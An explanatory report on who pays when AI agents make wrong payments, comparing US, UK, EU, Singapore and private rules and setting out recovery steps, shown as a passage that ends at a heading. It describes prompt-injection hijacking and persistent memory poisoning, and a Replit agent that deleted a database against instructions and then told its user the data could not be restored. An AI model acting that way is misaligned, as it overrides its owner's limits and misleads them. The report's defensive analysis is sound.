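| Employee theft | Money that an employee steals | Policies commonly define an employee as a human being, and nobody at the company stole anything |
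| Funds-transfer fraud | Orders that a thief sends to the bank without the company's knowledge | The company's own agent sent the order |
| Computer fraud | Money lost directly through someone's misuse of a computer | The insurer may say that the decision to pay caused the loss, not the forged email |
| Social-engineering fraud | Payments that staff make because someone deceived them | The limit is often low, and the policy may require an employee to be deceived or to verify new bank details by phone |

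US courts have disagreed about whether computer-fraud insurance covers losses involving forged emails. In 2018, a federal appeals court made an insurer cover about $4.8 million that the software company Medidata lost after its employees received fake emails. In 2016, another appeals court had let an insurer refuse a claim by the oil company Apache because the email was only one step in a series of events that led to the payments. When an agent reads an email and pays without any human decision, that series is shorter, so a company might find it easier to argue that the email directly caused the loss.

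Social-engineering cover fits the $180,000 wire best. Suppose the policy has a $50,000 limit and a $10,000 deductible that comes off the loss before the limit applies. The insurer would pay $50,000 of the $70,000, and the company would bear the other $20,000. If the policy required a phone call to the vendor and the agent never made one, the insurer might pay nothing.

The company also needs to describe the payment consistently to its bank and its insurer. It may want to tell the bank that it never authorized the wire, while its social-engineering policy covers payments that it was tricked into authorizing. It can avoid the conflict by reporting the same facts to both and reading the policy before it calls the wire authorized or unauthorized.

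Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and damage to other people's property, so these exclusions wouldn't affect a claim for stolen money. The company should look for similar wording when it renews its crime and cyber policies.

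### The forger and the real vendor

The forger owes the company the whole $70,000, and a criminal court can order him to repay it if the police catch him. Often they don't catch him, or he has already spent the money. If the wire went to a money mule, the mule may be easier to find but may have kept none of it.

If the forger copied a real invoice, the company normally also still owes the vendor $180,000, because paying a thief doesn't settle that debt. The company may be able to argue that the vendor should share the loss if the forger sent his email from the vendor's hacked mailbox, because US courts in such disputes often consider which business was better placed to prevent the fraud. The vendor would then argue that the company shouldn't have let its agent accept new bank details without a phone call to confirm them.

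## Other ways to divide the loss: Britain, the European Union, Singapore and private guarantees

In the United States, Ana bears the $2,400 loss if her assistant made a mistake, and she may bear it if an outsider hijacked the assistant. Britain, the European Union and Singapore divide such losses differently, and American Express has promised to cover some purchases that agents get wrong. Legislators writing rules for agents could borrow from any of the four. The comparison below assumes that Ana lives in each place in turn and loses 2,400 in the local currency.

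### Britain's separate rules for theft and trickery

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a British bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It can miss that deadline only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities. The customer may owe up to £35 if a thief used her card or login, but nothing if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment.

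Ana bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she intentionally or through gross negligence failed to protect her login details. Even in variant 1, where a thief stole her password from the agent supplier, her bank could argue that she intentionally exposed it by typing it into the assistant. US law doesn't allow that argument. Her defence depends partly on whether the supplier is a licensed payment company, because British law lets customers use their login details with such companies. She would owe nothing if the bank had skipped a second login check that the law required. The bank bears the loss of the £600 that left after her report, unless she acted fraudulently.

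A separate scheme covers people whom a fraudster tricks into making a payment themselves. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to reimburse them for payments between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank normally pays within five business days, though it can pause that deadline to gather information, and the recipient's bank then reimburses it for half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100. If Ana qualified and her bank deducted the full £100, she would get £2,300, and each bank would pay £1,150.

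The scheme excludes customers who took part in the fraud and those who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank. The negligence exception and the £100 deduction don't apply to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad or ordinary disputes with a seller. It does cover very small businesses, but one that lost £180,000 would get back at most £85,000.

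In the scheme's early months, victims recovered between 85% and 90% of the money lost in cases it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The figure excludes victims whose payments didn't qualify.

Ana might not qualify in variant 2, where an outsider hijacked her assistant. The scheme covers fraud that deceives a consumer into paying, but the outsider deceived her software. Her bank could therefore argue that Ana authorised the payment, because the assistant used her login, and that nobody tricked her. But if the bank treats the assistant's order as Ana's, it should also treat the deception of the assistant as a deception of Ana.

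In variant 3, nobody committed fraud, so the scam scheme doesn't apply. Ana would have to show that she never consented to the payment. That would be difficult because she gave the assistant general permission to pay people, so she would probably bear the loss.

### The European Union's current rules and their replacement

Britain's rules on unauthorised payments come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which has the same next-day refund and the same exception for intent and gross negligence, but a €50 limit instead of £35. The directive describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a card's security details beside the card, where anyone can find them. Giving a password to a well-known assistant seems less careless than that, but the bank could again argue that Ana did it intentionally.

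The directive also requires two independent checks for most online payments, such as a password and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to a particular amount and recipient. This might have prevented Ana's loss, since an assistant can type a password but can't supply her fingerprint. The checks would not help if the bank texted a code to a phone whose messages the assistant could read. Suresh, who leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay, points out in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the same checks can stop agents from completing purchases their owners want.

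A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace much of the directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its main terms on November 27, 2025, but banks will have well over a year to prepare after formal adoption, so the 2015 rules still apply. Three of the agreed changes matter for agents:

- **Payments a fraudster starts or alters.** Parliament described the deal as treating these as unauthorised, with the bank liable for the full amount. Ana could say that the outsider in variant 2 started her payment by way of the assistant.
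- **Fraudsters posing as the customer's bank.** The bank must refund a customer whom they trick, if she reports the fraud to the police and to the bank.
- **Online platforms.** A platform that learns of fraudulent content and leaves it up must compensate the banks that refunded its victims.

None of these changes would help Ana in variant 3, because there was no fraudster.

### Singapore's order of responsibility

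Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, starts from a list of duties. Banks must alert customers to outgoing payments in real time, provide a kill switch, and impose a 12-hour wait on risky transactions after someone activates a new digital security token. They must also watch for accounts that are emptying quickly. Telecom firms must block text messages that come from unapproved sources but carry a registered sender's name, and scan texts for links to known scam sites.

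When a customer loses money, investigators check the bank first because it holds her money. If the bank failed in a duty and this contributed to the loss, it repays everything. If the bank met its duties but the telecom firm didn't, the telecom firm repays everything. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss, though she can still complain to a dispute service or sue.

The framework covers only phishing, in which a customer follows a link to a fake site and enters her login details. Ana did not do this, so the framework would not help her in any of the three variants. The closest case would be an assistant that entered her password on a fake bank page. It is unclear whether the assistant's mistake would count as hers.

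Ana would have to rely on other rules. Under separate guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, customers should not disclose their access codes to third parties. She would probably bear the loss, equivalent to £2,400, unless her bank was at fault. Singapore's method of dividing losses is a useful model for agents, though it does not currently cover them.

### American Express's promise

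In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from errors by AI agents. The protection isn't available yet. According to the preliminary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, it will apply only if:

- the customer has an American Express credit card issued in the US;
- the agent has registered with the company and uses its developer kit;
- the agent has sent American Express the instructions that the customer approved;
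- the purchase departs from those instructions; and
- the customer has started a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

The company would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. It may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel. It can change the terms at any time. Cardholders keep their ordinary right to dispute a charge.

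American Express published the method for recording instructions on October 13. The customer approves limits, such as a merchant and a budget, and the system creates an identifier and a digital token as proof. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that it uses in place of the card number. Before the purchase goes through, American Express can compare it with the approved limits. As of October, no company had connected a live service to the system, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

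Merchants can also choose to send the contents of the shopping cart to help settle disputes, an American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026). American Express expects fewer disputes because only verified agents will get payment credentials, according to Fortune (2026).

None of this would help Ana, whose assistant made a bank transfer. Suppose she had registered her card with an approved agent and asked it to buy a particular laptop for up to $1,200. If a thief stole the card details, the ordinary rules on unauthorised charges would apply. If the agent misread her request and bought a $2,400 model, American Express would cover the error once she had tried to return the laptop. It should also cover a purchase caused by a hijacker, because the terms cover departures from her instructions and don't exclude those an outsider causes.

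But a hijacker might tamper with the instructions before she approves them. In the test by Aviv and colleagues, a user approved an $80 limit for a $50 camera. The purchase matched the approved limit, so such a guarantee might not pay. The promise also covers only the cardholder. Suresh notes that it doesn't settle how much of the loss the merchant must bear when the agent, rather than a thief, caused the dispute.

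### Who would pay for Ana's first payment

| Arrangement | Variant 1: a thief | Variant 2: a hijacked assistant | Variant 3: the assistant's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Her bank, unless it proves that she exposed her password intentionally or through gross negligence | Her bank if the payment was unauthorised; both banks if the scam scheme applies; otherwise Ana | Probably Ana |
| EU, current rules | Her bank, with the same exception | Her bank if the payment was unauthorised; otherwise Ana | Probably Ana |
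| EU, agreed new rules | Her bank, in most cases | Her bank, if the outsider counts as having started the payment | Probably Ana |
| Singapore | Probably Ana, because there was no phishing | Probably Ana | Ana |
| American Express, for a card purchase through a registered agent | American Express or the merchant, under ordinary card rules | Probably American Express | American Express, if her instructions were specific |

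Only the private guarantee covers an agent's honest mistake. The public rules protect people against thieves and fraudsters, and variant 3 involves neither.

### Refund first or prove first

Britain and the EU make the bank refund an unauthorised payment before it has finished investigating. In Singapore, someone must first establish whether a firm breached a duty. The American Express terms also require proof before a payout, but the agent has to supply the most important evidence before the purchase.

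With a quick refund, as with provisional credit in the United States, the customer doesn't have to wait for the supplier's log to get the money back. A bank can do without £2,400 for a few weeks much more easily than Ana can.

Quick refunds also attract false claims, and merchants without a record of the instructions will struggle to answer a shopper who says that her agent "went rogue", as Suresh points out. A rule could reduce this problem by letting the bank take back the refund if the log later proves that the customer wanted the payment. It could also require the customer to ask the supplier for the log as soon as she claims, without delaying the refund if the supplier doesn't reply.

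### One payer or several

A fixed split like Britain's is quick because neither bank has to prove the other was at fault. It also gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for mule accounts. But it would be unfair in variant 3 if the assistant paid a roofer with the wrong name, since the roofer's bank did nothing to cause the mistake.

Singapore's approach makes the firm at fault pay, but a firm can owe as much for a small failure as for a large one. A bank that sent an alert late could owe the whole loss even if the telecom firm had also let a fake text through. A rule for agents could combine the two methods. The customer's bank would pay her first, then recover the money from the recipient's bank, the supplier or both, in shares that depend on what caused the loss. She would not have to wait for the firms to agree on those shares.

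### A customer share

Britain lets banks deduct up to £100 from scam refunds, partly to keep customers careful. That amount probably wouldn't change how someone uses an assistant. Months before the loss, Ana chose how much access to give hers, and she probably wasn't thinking about a deduction. She would notice a rule that depended on that choice. For instance, she might bear none of the loss if she used an agent with a spending limit and a list of approved payees, but £250 of it if she gave the agent her main banking password.

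The gross-negligence test gives customers a much stronger reason to be careful, but it is too unpredictable for cases involving agents. A customer who shares a password with an assistant could lose £35 or everything, depending on whether the sharing counts as gross negligence, and customers have no court rulings to guide them.

### Whether agent suppliers should pay

Neither the British nor the Singaporean rules make the supplier that built the agent cover any of the loss. Yet only the supplier can change how the agent treats a suspicious email or how well it protects stored passwords. Suppliers already face some legal risk, but few people would sue them over $2,400. The law firm Goodwin points out in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that following the card networks' rules doesn't prevent customers from suing for breach of contract or for payments beyond the agent's authority.

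Singapore's treatment of telecom firms offers a model for agent suppliers. A telecom firm doesn't handle the stolen money, but it carries the messages that make the theft possible, and it has to pay if it neglects listed precautions. The EU's agreed rule for online platforms is based on a similar idea. For an agent supplier, the precautions might include asking the owner before the first payment to a new recipient, protecting stored credentials, keeping complete logs for a year and stopping the agent within minutes of a report.

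Suppliers have a serious objection to covering these losses. A telecom firm can check whether a text came from an approved source, but nobody yet knows how to make an agent that never misreads a task and can't be hijacked. A supplier that charges $20 a month could lose $2,400 from one bad payment, which is ten years of that customer's fees. Small suppliers might close, and large ones might refuse to let agents pay anyone. Owners would then lose a useful product or turn to open-source agents with no company behind them.

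A duty-based rule doesn't make suppliers insure every mistake. A supplier that had asked Ana to confirm the new recipient would owe nothing, even if the underlying model was easy to fool. And if failures are rare, even full liability would be cheap. If one customer in 10,000 lost $2,400 each year, covering those losses would cost 24 cents per customer a year. At one in 100 it would cost $24, but an agent that fails that often probably shouldn't make payments without asking for confirmation.

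The reply is convincing for suppliers that store banking passwords or send payments, but weaker for open-source software. A volunteer who published some code can't sensibly owe a stranger $2,400, so the loss would have to stay with the owner or her bank, as it does now. A duty-based rule would also leave Ana with the loss in variant 3 if the supplier had taken every listed precaution, unless legislators added a refund for that case.

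Suppliers may eventually want to offer guarantees for commercial reasons. PYMNTS found that only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. Suresh reports that half the consumers in Worldpay's survey said fraud protections would make them trust such purchases more.

### What the industry proposes

On September 22, 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published the joint paper *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. Its principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The banks want every party to a purchase to help resolve disputes, and want liability to depend on where a risk or error enters, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). They also want records of what the customer asked for, to help investigate fraud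 and recover money.

Under that principle, the supplier would pay in variant 3 and often in variant 1. In variant 2, who pays would depend on whether the error began with the forged message, the agent that acted on it or the bank that opened the thief's account. The principle is fair but doesn't quickly settle the cases people are most likely to dispute. It would also move losses away from banks, which is presumably part of its appeal to the six banks that signed.

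The banks plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including a requirement to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, according to The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*. They also warn that agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the group's next step is a paper on how to apply them.

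The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES), an industry group, had published its own paper with the consultancy FS Vector a few months earlier. The paper applies three ideas from the law on human agents: verify that the agent acts for the customer, establish what the customer allowed it to do, and decide in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong. The coalition concludes that existing US payments law is mostly workable and that companies can fill the gaps with shared standards.

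Meta, which makes an AI assistant, joined the coalition to present the paper in June. FS Vector's event page, *Agentic Payments* (2026), lists getting ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention" among the topics. Companies that write their own standards can act faster than a legislature, but an agent supplier has little reason to volunteer to share the losses, while the six banks have reason to want suppliers to do so. A regulator should expect each group to favour a division of losses that suits its members.

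### Regulators in 2026

British, EU and Singaporean authorities don't appear to have issued refund rules specific to payments that agents start. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a May post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises the question of how payment law that requires definite answers can work with AI systems that behave unpredictably. Posts on the blog express the staff's own views. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to identify wider risks before private standards become fixed.

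The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes a survey of British merchants in which 58% reported already seeing purchases by agents, but only 41% had high confidence in the rules on who pays when a customer disputes one.

An IMF note from 2026 also treats liability for agents' payments as unresolved. It suggests separating the part of a system that works out what the customer wants from the part that authorises payment, so that fixed rules still control the money. In Singapore, a public-private roundtable discussed accountability and liability for agents on November 16, according to GFTN, but it was an industry event, not a regulator's decision. *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that remarks by financial officials in different parts of the world the same day raised the question of how a bank can tell whether a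 customer's agent has authority to move money.

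## Giving the owner back the account and deciding whether the agent may return

Ana still needs an account she can use, whoever ends up paying for the $2,400. After a takeover, the bank has to return control to the owner while keeping the thief out. But an owner whose own AI agent misused the account may want to give that agent some control again.

### Proving who the owner is

Someone who calls to unlock Ana's account could be the person who emptied it. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Account takeover fraud*, intruders may change the email address and phone number on an account, which locks the owner out and makes it harder for the bank to reach her. The bank should therefore rely only on contact details it held before the trouble started.

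FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, joint guidance from US bank regulators in 2021, lists ways a bank can confirm a customer's identity before resetting a password. The bank can call a number already on file, send a code to a device the customer registered earlier, or check her identity by secure video. The guidance warns against relying only on personal questions, and an assistant that has read years of Ana's email could answer most of them.

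More detailed rules appear in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency. They don't bind banks, but the regulators' guidance refers banks to NIST's work. NIST recognizes four general ways to recover an account, and an agent could interfere with each:

| Method | How it works | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | The owner keeps a long random code offline and can use it once | She photographed it or copied it into notes the agent can search |
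| Issued code | The service sends a short code, valid for 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, or 21 days by post within the contiguous US | The agent reads her email or texts |
| Recovery contact | The service sends a code to someone she trusts, who passes it on | The friend forwards it to her email |
| Repeated identity check | She proves her identity again, for example with official documents | The service accepts uploads, and the agent has scans of her documents |

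To recover an account with a two-factor login, NIST requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login factor that still works, or a repeated identity check. A thief who controls only Ana's email would fail, but her assistant could pass because it has her password and can read an emailed code.

Cancelling the password first closes that gap. NIST tells services to cancel compromised credentials promptly, but it describes "compromised" mainly as loss, theft and unauthorized copying, and Ana gave the assistant the password herself. She should ask the bank to cancel it, because NIST also requires services to cancel credentials at the owner's request.

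The bank must also notify the owner of every recovery, usually electronically. An assistant that manages Ana's inbox could file the notice away before she sees it, so the bank should send a letter too. The safest way for her to recover the account is to visit a branch with identification. If her bank has no branches, it can call a phone the assistant can't use and check her documents on live video.

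### Making the account safe to use

The bank next removes whatever the intruder added. NIST requires services to record every credential linked to an account and when they added it, so the bank has a list to work from. After a theft, the bank can often undo every change since the break-in. With an agent, the period to review begins on the day Ana connected it, perhaps months ago, and she may have asked for some of the changes herself. So she has to go through the devices, phone numbers, payees and scheduled transfers with the bank and say which ones she wants to keep.

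She should set her new password on a device the assistant has never used. If the assistant runs in her laptop's browser and the browser saves the password, the assistant may regain access within minutes.

Someone who knows her account and routing numbers can still try to pull money out by ACH debit after she changes her password. A new account number is therefore worth the trouble in variant 1, where the thief probably saw the old one. In variant 3, where the assistant misread its task, changing the number would mostly cause missed bill payments.

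If Ana changes accounts, she should list a full year of payments so that she doesn't forget annual ones such as an insurance premium. She can move her wages first, then her rent and other bills, while the bank keeps the old account open for deposits and approved debits. She should do this herself rather than give it to the assistant.

The bank can then lift its hold in stages. The waiting periods here are only examples:

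| What has happened | What Ana can do |
|---|---|
| Staff have confirmed her identity | Withdraw cash and pay rent and bills that she set up before connecting the assistant |
| She has new credentials and has checked the devices and payees | Use a new card and pay people she has paid before |
| A week has passed without a suspicious login | Add new payees, with a low daily limit and a phone call before the first payment |
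| A month has passed without further trouble | Use the account with its normal limits |

During this period, the bank should look for attempts to use the old password. They could come from a thief, or from an assistant whose morning balance check is still scheduled. Once the supplier confirms that it has ended that task, any further attempts deserve more suspicion.

### How often victims are hit again

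In the year to March 2026, 25.6% of the 6,188 people who contacted a US nonprofit for identity crime victims were dealing with two or more incidents, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026). Account takeover affected 18% of people with one incident, 51% with two, 68% with three and 80% with four or more.

Some of that increase is unavoidable, because each extra incident is another chance of a takeover. But if every incident independently had an 18% chance of being a takeover, the figures for two, three and four incidents would be only about 33%, 45% and 55%. The center attributes the increase to criminals using a victim's email or phone account to reset passwords elsewhere. Email accounts made up 16% of takeovers among people with several incidents, compared with 9% among those with one.

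The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025) also documents repeat crimes. Among victims in its survey of general consumers, 31.5% had been victims twice in the past year and 24.6% three times. Both reports count many kinds of identity crime, including stolen social media accounts, and neither measures how often thieves return to the same bank account. Their findings justify a period of close monitoring but don't establish how long it should last.

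### Owners who remain locked out

Precautions can also keep innocent owners from their money. In 2024, the CFPB said customers had been unable to access frozen funds "for weeks or months". Some banks hadn't told customers how to restore their accounts, and some had blocked calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts, as PaymentsJournal reported.

Nobody knows how common this is, because neither banks nor regulators publish counts of closed accounts. American Banker describes an analysis of more than 609,000 consumer complaints filed over six months. About 3% (roughly 18,000) concerned abrupt closures, frozen money or ended relationships with a bank. The analysts used AI to sort the complaints, and many of the customers may never have suffered a takeover. *After Lombard man says Chase froze over $40K of his money* (Knowles, 2026) reports on Chase customers near Chicago who said the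 bank had locked their accounts over fraud that never happened.

Closing an account can hurt its owner more than freezing it. Complaints collected by the Senate Banking Committee describe waits of 30 to 60 days for the remaining money, and one customer said the bank had offered no way to appeal. Agencies such as ChexSystems also keep lists of people whose accounts banks have closed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) says 80% of banks use a consumer reporting agency to decide on new account applications. If Ana's bank closed her account because of her assistant, she could have trouble opening another one.

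(Some victims leave by choice. An undated document from the payments company Cybersource says that 42% of takeover victims closed the affected account.)

Regulators have sometimes punished banks for freezing accounts too readily. In 2022, the CFPB acted against a large bank whose fraud filter had frozen accounts holding unemployment benefits, and another regulator fined the bank $125 million, according to JD Supra. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) still argues that overaggressive fraud algorithms shut innocent people out. In earlier testimony, it proposed extending the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to consumers who can't reach their money because of a freeze or closure, with exceptions for court orders and money obtained by fraud.

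Even without a change in the law, Ana's bank could tell her which stage she has reached, what she must do next and whom to call. If it gives her a new account number, it should record the change as a response to fraud against her, not as an account closed for misconduct.

### Why the cause may still be there

Revoking credentials locks out a thief, but an agent that is later given a new credential may repeat the same payment, because the password did not cause the first one.

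Many agents keep notes between tasks. Suppose the outsider in variant 2, who hijacked Ana's assistant, got it to save a note that his account belonged to her roofer. The note would remain after the bank ended the session and changed the password. Guda and colleagues cite research that distinguishes attacks that take effect immediately from those that last for a session or carry over into later ones.

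The team's own system had a similar fault without an attacker. An outdated policy remained in its document store, so the agents kept demanding extra identity checks from customers who no longer needed them. The team found some of its most serious failures, including this one, through internal audit rather than simulated attacks. An investigator should therefore check an agent's notes and reference files even when nobody suspects a hijacking.

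The cause may also be in the agent's settings or in a web page it reads every morning. In the company's case, the agent may have saved the thief's account number as the vendor's new bank details. Deleting the forged email would leave that record in place, and the company could send the thief more money when it pays the real vendor's next invoice.

### A test for letting the agent back

No customer wants a thief back, but Ana may well want her assistant. An agent should meet these conditions, in this order, before it can pay anyone without supervision again:

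1. **Someone has found the cause.** The records explain why the agent made the payment. If they are missing, the agent can return only to work that can't move money.
2. **The owner and the supplier have removed the cause.** They delete false notes and payee details, correct the settings and block the harmful source. They then repeat the task on a copy of the agent that has no access to real money.
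3. **A limited token has replaced the password.** The bank issues the token to this agent alone, with an expiry date and only the permissions its job requires.
4. **The bank enforces limits on spending and payees.** Limits in the agent's own settings aren't enough, because an outsider who hijacks the agent may be able to bypass them.
5. **A person approves every payment during a trial period.** The approver compares the payee's account number with a source the agent can't edit.
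6. **A named person can revoke the agent's access.** That person knows how to do it, has a deputy, and is available from the first day of the trial.

Finding and removing the cause comes before the token because an agent with a false payee in its notes could still send the thief money up to the new limit. The limits come before the trial because a person can approve an inflated price, as happened in the test by Aviv and colleagues.

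One successful repeat of the task is weak evidence that the agent is fixed, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. If a remaining fault causes an error once in 20 attempts, there is still a 36% chance that 20 repeats will all go well. That chance falls below 5% only after 59 repeats. Running that many is practical when no real money is involved, but they test only the known cause. Another outsider could hijack the agent with a different message, so an agent that has been hijacked needs tight limits even after a convincing fix.

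The same arithmetic applies to the trial, which should last for a set number of payments rather than weeks. A company's agent might make 60 payments in two weeks, while Ana's assistant might need more than a year to make that many. For a household, it makes more sense to keep human approval permanently.

The agent must also be unable to complete the approval step itself. NIST says that a device for confirming a login must let the user show intent, for example by pressing a button, and that a face scan may not be enough because the camera could capture the user's face while they are doing something else. A physical button on a separate security key would suit payment approvals, since an agent that controls Ana's laptop could click a button on the screen.

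### Who should certify the fix

The supplier can best explain what went wrong, because it usually has the logs and can change the software, but it also has a commercial interest in declaring the problem solved. The owner knows what she asked for but can't inspect a language model. The bank can confirm that the old password no longer works and that the token has the right limits. However, it has no access to the agent's notes, and it has good reason not to vouch for another company's product.

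The supplier and the bank should each certify only what they can check. The supplier would explain the cause and the repair in writing and provide the results of the repeated task. The bank would confirm the credentials and limits. The owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, since she could again be liable for much of any new loss.

For a large loss, a company should also pay an independent reviewer to check the supplier's explanation. A review would cost too much for a $2,400 payment, so a consumer might reasonably ask the supplier instead to guarantee that it will cover a repeat of the same fault.

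### When the agent should stay out

An owner should refuse to let the agent make payments if the supplier won't share its records, if the same fault has happened twice, or if the agent can work only with the owner's full banking password. Refusing may also be sensible when the benefit is small. Suppose the agent saves Ana time worth $300 a year. If it had a one-in-five chance each year of losing another $2,400, the expected yearly loss would be $480, and she would be better off without it. With an enforced $200 limit on her total yearly losses, the same risk would cost her at most $40 a year on average.

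Banks have reasons to refuse the agent, since they can't supervise it and may have to investigate every payment it gets wrong. But a customer who can't connect the agent openly may secretly give it her new password, which brings back the original risk. National Law Review suggests that banks consider an approved connection with permissions and limits for each agent, and says that offering one could strengthen a bank's argument that sharing a password was unreasonable. Several large banks currently refuse to let outside agents make payments at all. A bank that refuses can still keep the owner's account open.

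### Ana's assistant and the company's Friday payments

Ana goes to a branch with her driver's license on the day she reports the payments. Staff cancel her password, register her new phone and go through her payees with her. Her rent goes out on time from the $6,000 left in the account.

If Ana's bank offers only read-only connections, the assistant can't meet the third condition for making payments. It can come back to read her balance and remind her about bills, provided the supplier has found and fixed the cause. In variant 1, that means closing the security hole that let a thief steal her password. In variant 2, it also means clearing the assistant's notes and blocking the outsider's message. In variant 3, the supplier has to explain how the assistant misread its task. Ana sends all payments herself. If she wants the assistant to shop for her, she can give it a separate card with a low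 limit that the issuer enforces.

Suppose the company discovers the forged email on Wednesday and has to pay 40 suppliers on Friday. It has less time, but it shouldn't rush the agent through the test. On Thursday, the bank calls two employees at the phone numbers in the original account documents and gives each a separate login. The employees take the suppliers' account numbers from a backup made before the forged email arrived, not from the agent's records.

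If 36 of the account numbers match earlier successful payments, one employee can enter those payments and the other can approve them. For the remaining four suppliers, someone calls a phone number from an old contract before sending any money. One of those payments may have to wait until Monday, but a late fee would cost far less than another misdirected wire.

The agent can return later with its own token and a list of approved accounts. Two employees must act together to change the list. The FFIEC recommends similar dual approval for business payments. The company's finance director approves the agent's first 60 payments, and either she or a deputy can revoke its access.

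## When the harm is not a payment from the owner's account

An agent can do serious harm without sending a payment. It can run up a bill, delete records, reveal secrets or break into the systems of someone its owner has never dealt with. Banks did not design their takeover procedures for these harms, and some of their steps have no equivalent outside banking.

### Computing bills

Cloud providers rent out servers and bill for them afterwards, so a thief with a customer's software key can spend her money without touching her bank account. He often starts as many servers as he can and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, has a procedure for leaked keys:

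1. AWS looks for customers' keys in public places, such as code that programmers have published by accident.
2. When it finds one, it restricts the user the key belongs to. The restriction blocks costly or risky actions, such as starting servers and creating new users, but the key still works for some other things.
3. It opens a support case with instructions. The customer has to replace the key, check the activity log, and remove any users and servers she doesn't recognize, including in parts of the world where she never rents servers.
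4. She can then ask AWS to reduce the bill, which it decides case by case.

The automatic restriction has to be fast. When researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks deliberately exposed keys in 2023, AWS restricted them within about two minutes, and a thief was trying them a few minutes later. Since June 2024, Google Cloud has gone further by completely disabling exposed service-account keys by default.

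AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Any relief from the bill is therefore at Amazon's discretion. Around the end of 2014, the programmer Andrew Hoffman described how he had accidentally published his AWS keys and woken to find about 140 servers running and a bill of $2,375. Amazon dropped the charges. Ana lost almost the same amount, but unlike Hoffman, she has a legal right to recover all but $50 if a thief took it.

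Forgiving a bill is in some ways easier than refunding a bank transfer, because the provider hasn't sent money that it would need to recall, and running the servers costs it less than it charges. But the provider is also the company owed the money, and no outside rule governs when it should forgive the debt.

A customer whose own agent ran up the bill has a weaker case. Suppose a company asks its agent to speed up some data analysis, and on Friday evening the agent rents 40 servers at $30 an hour each. Someone notices 60 hours later, when the bill has reached $72,000. No key has leaked, so the automatic restriction never applies, and a new key wouldn't stop the agent from doing it again. The provider can say that the company's software ordered computing power and received it. The provider might waive the charges for a first mistake, but the company can't count on that.

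A budget alert might not have helped, because it usually sends only an email, and the charges it relies on can be hours out of date. A limit on how many servers the account can run would have worked better, provided the agent had no permission to raise it. With a limit of four, the same weekend would have cost $7,200.

### Deleted and disclosed data

Provisional credit works because Ana can pay her rent with any $2,400. A business that loses its customer records needs those particular records back.

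In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The software investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an application, had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. If the restoration had failed, the refund would not have replaced the records.

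When an agent deletes data, the nearest thing to a payment hold is to pause the agent and stop the system from deleting old backups, which many systems do on a schedule. The owner should first restore a backup to a separate copy and check it, because the agent may have damaged records before it deleted them. Restoring a good backup still loses any work done since it was made, which is 15 hours of work if the system made the backup at midnight and the agent deleted the database at 3 p.m. Backups also offer little protection if the agent's login can delete them.

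Disclosed data is harder to deal with, since nobody can prove that every copy is gone. An owner can ask a recipient to delete a file but has to take the recipient's word that it was deleted. The owner can replace some leaked data, such as a password, but not a medical history.

Prompt notice of a breach is often the most useful remedy, because it lets people change passwords and watch their accounts. Under European data-protection law, a company responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The deadline doesn't cover trade secrets, source code or statistics that identify nobody.

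### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Bank procedures treat the account's owner as the victim. When an agent harms an outsider, the owner looks like the attacker to that outsider, even though the owner may have lost something too.

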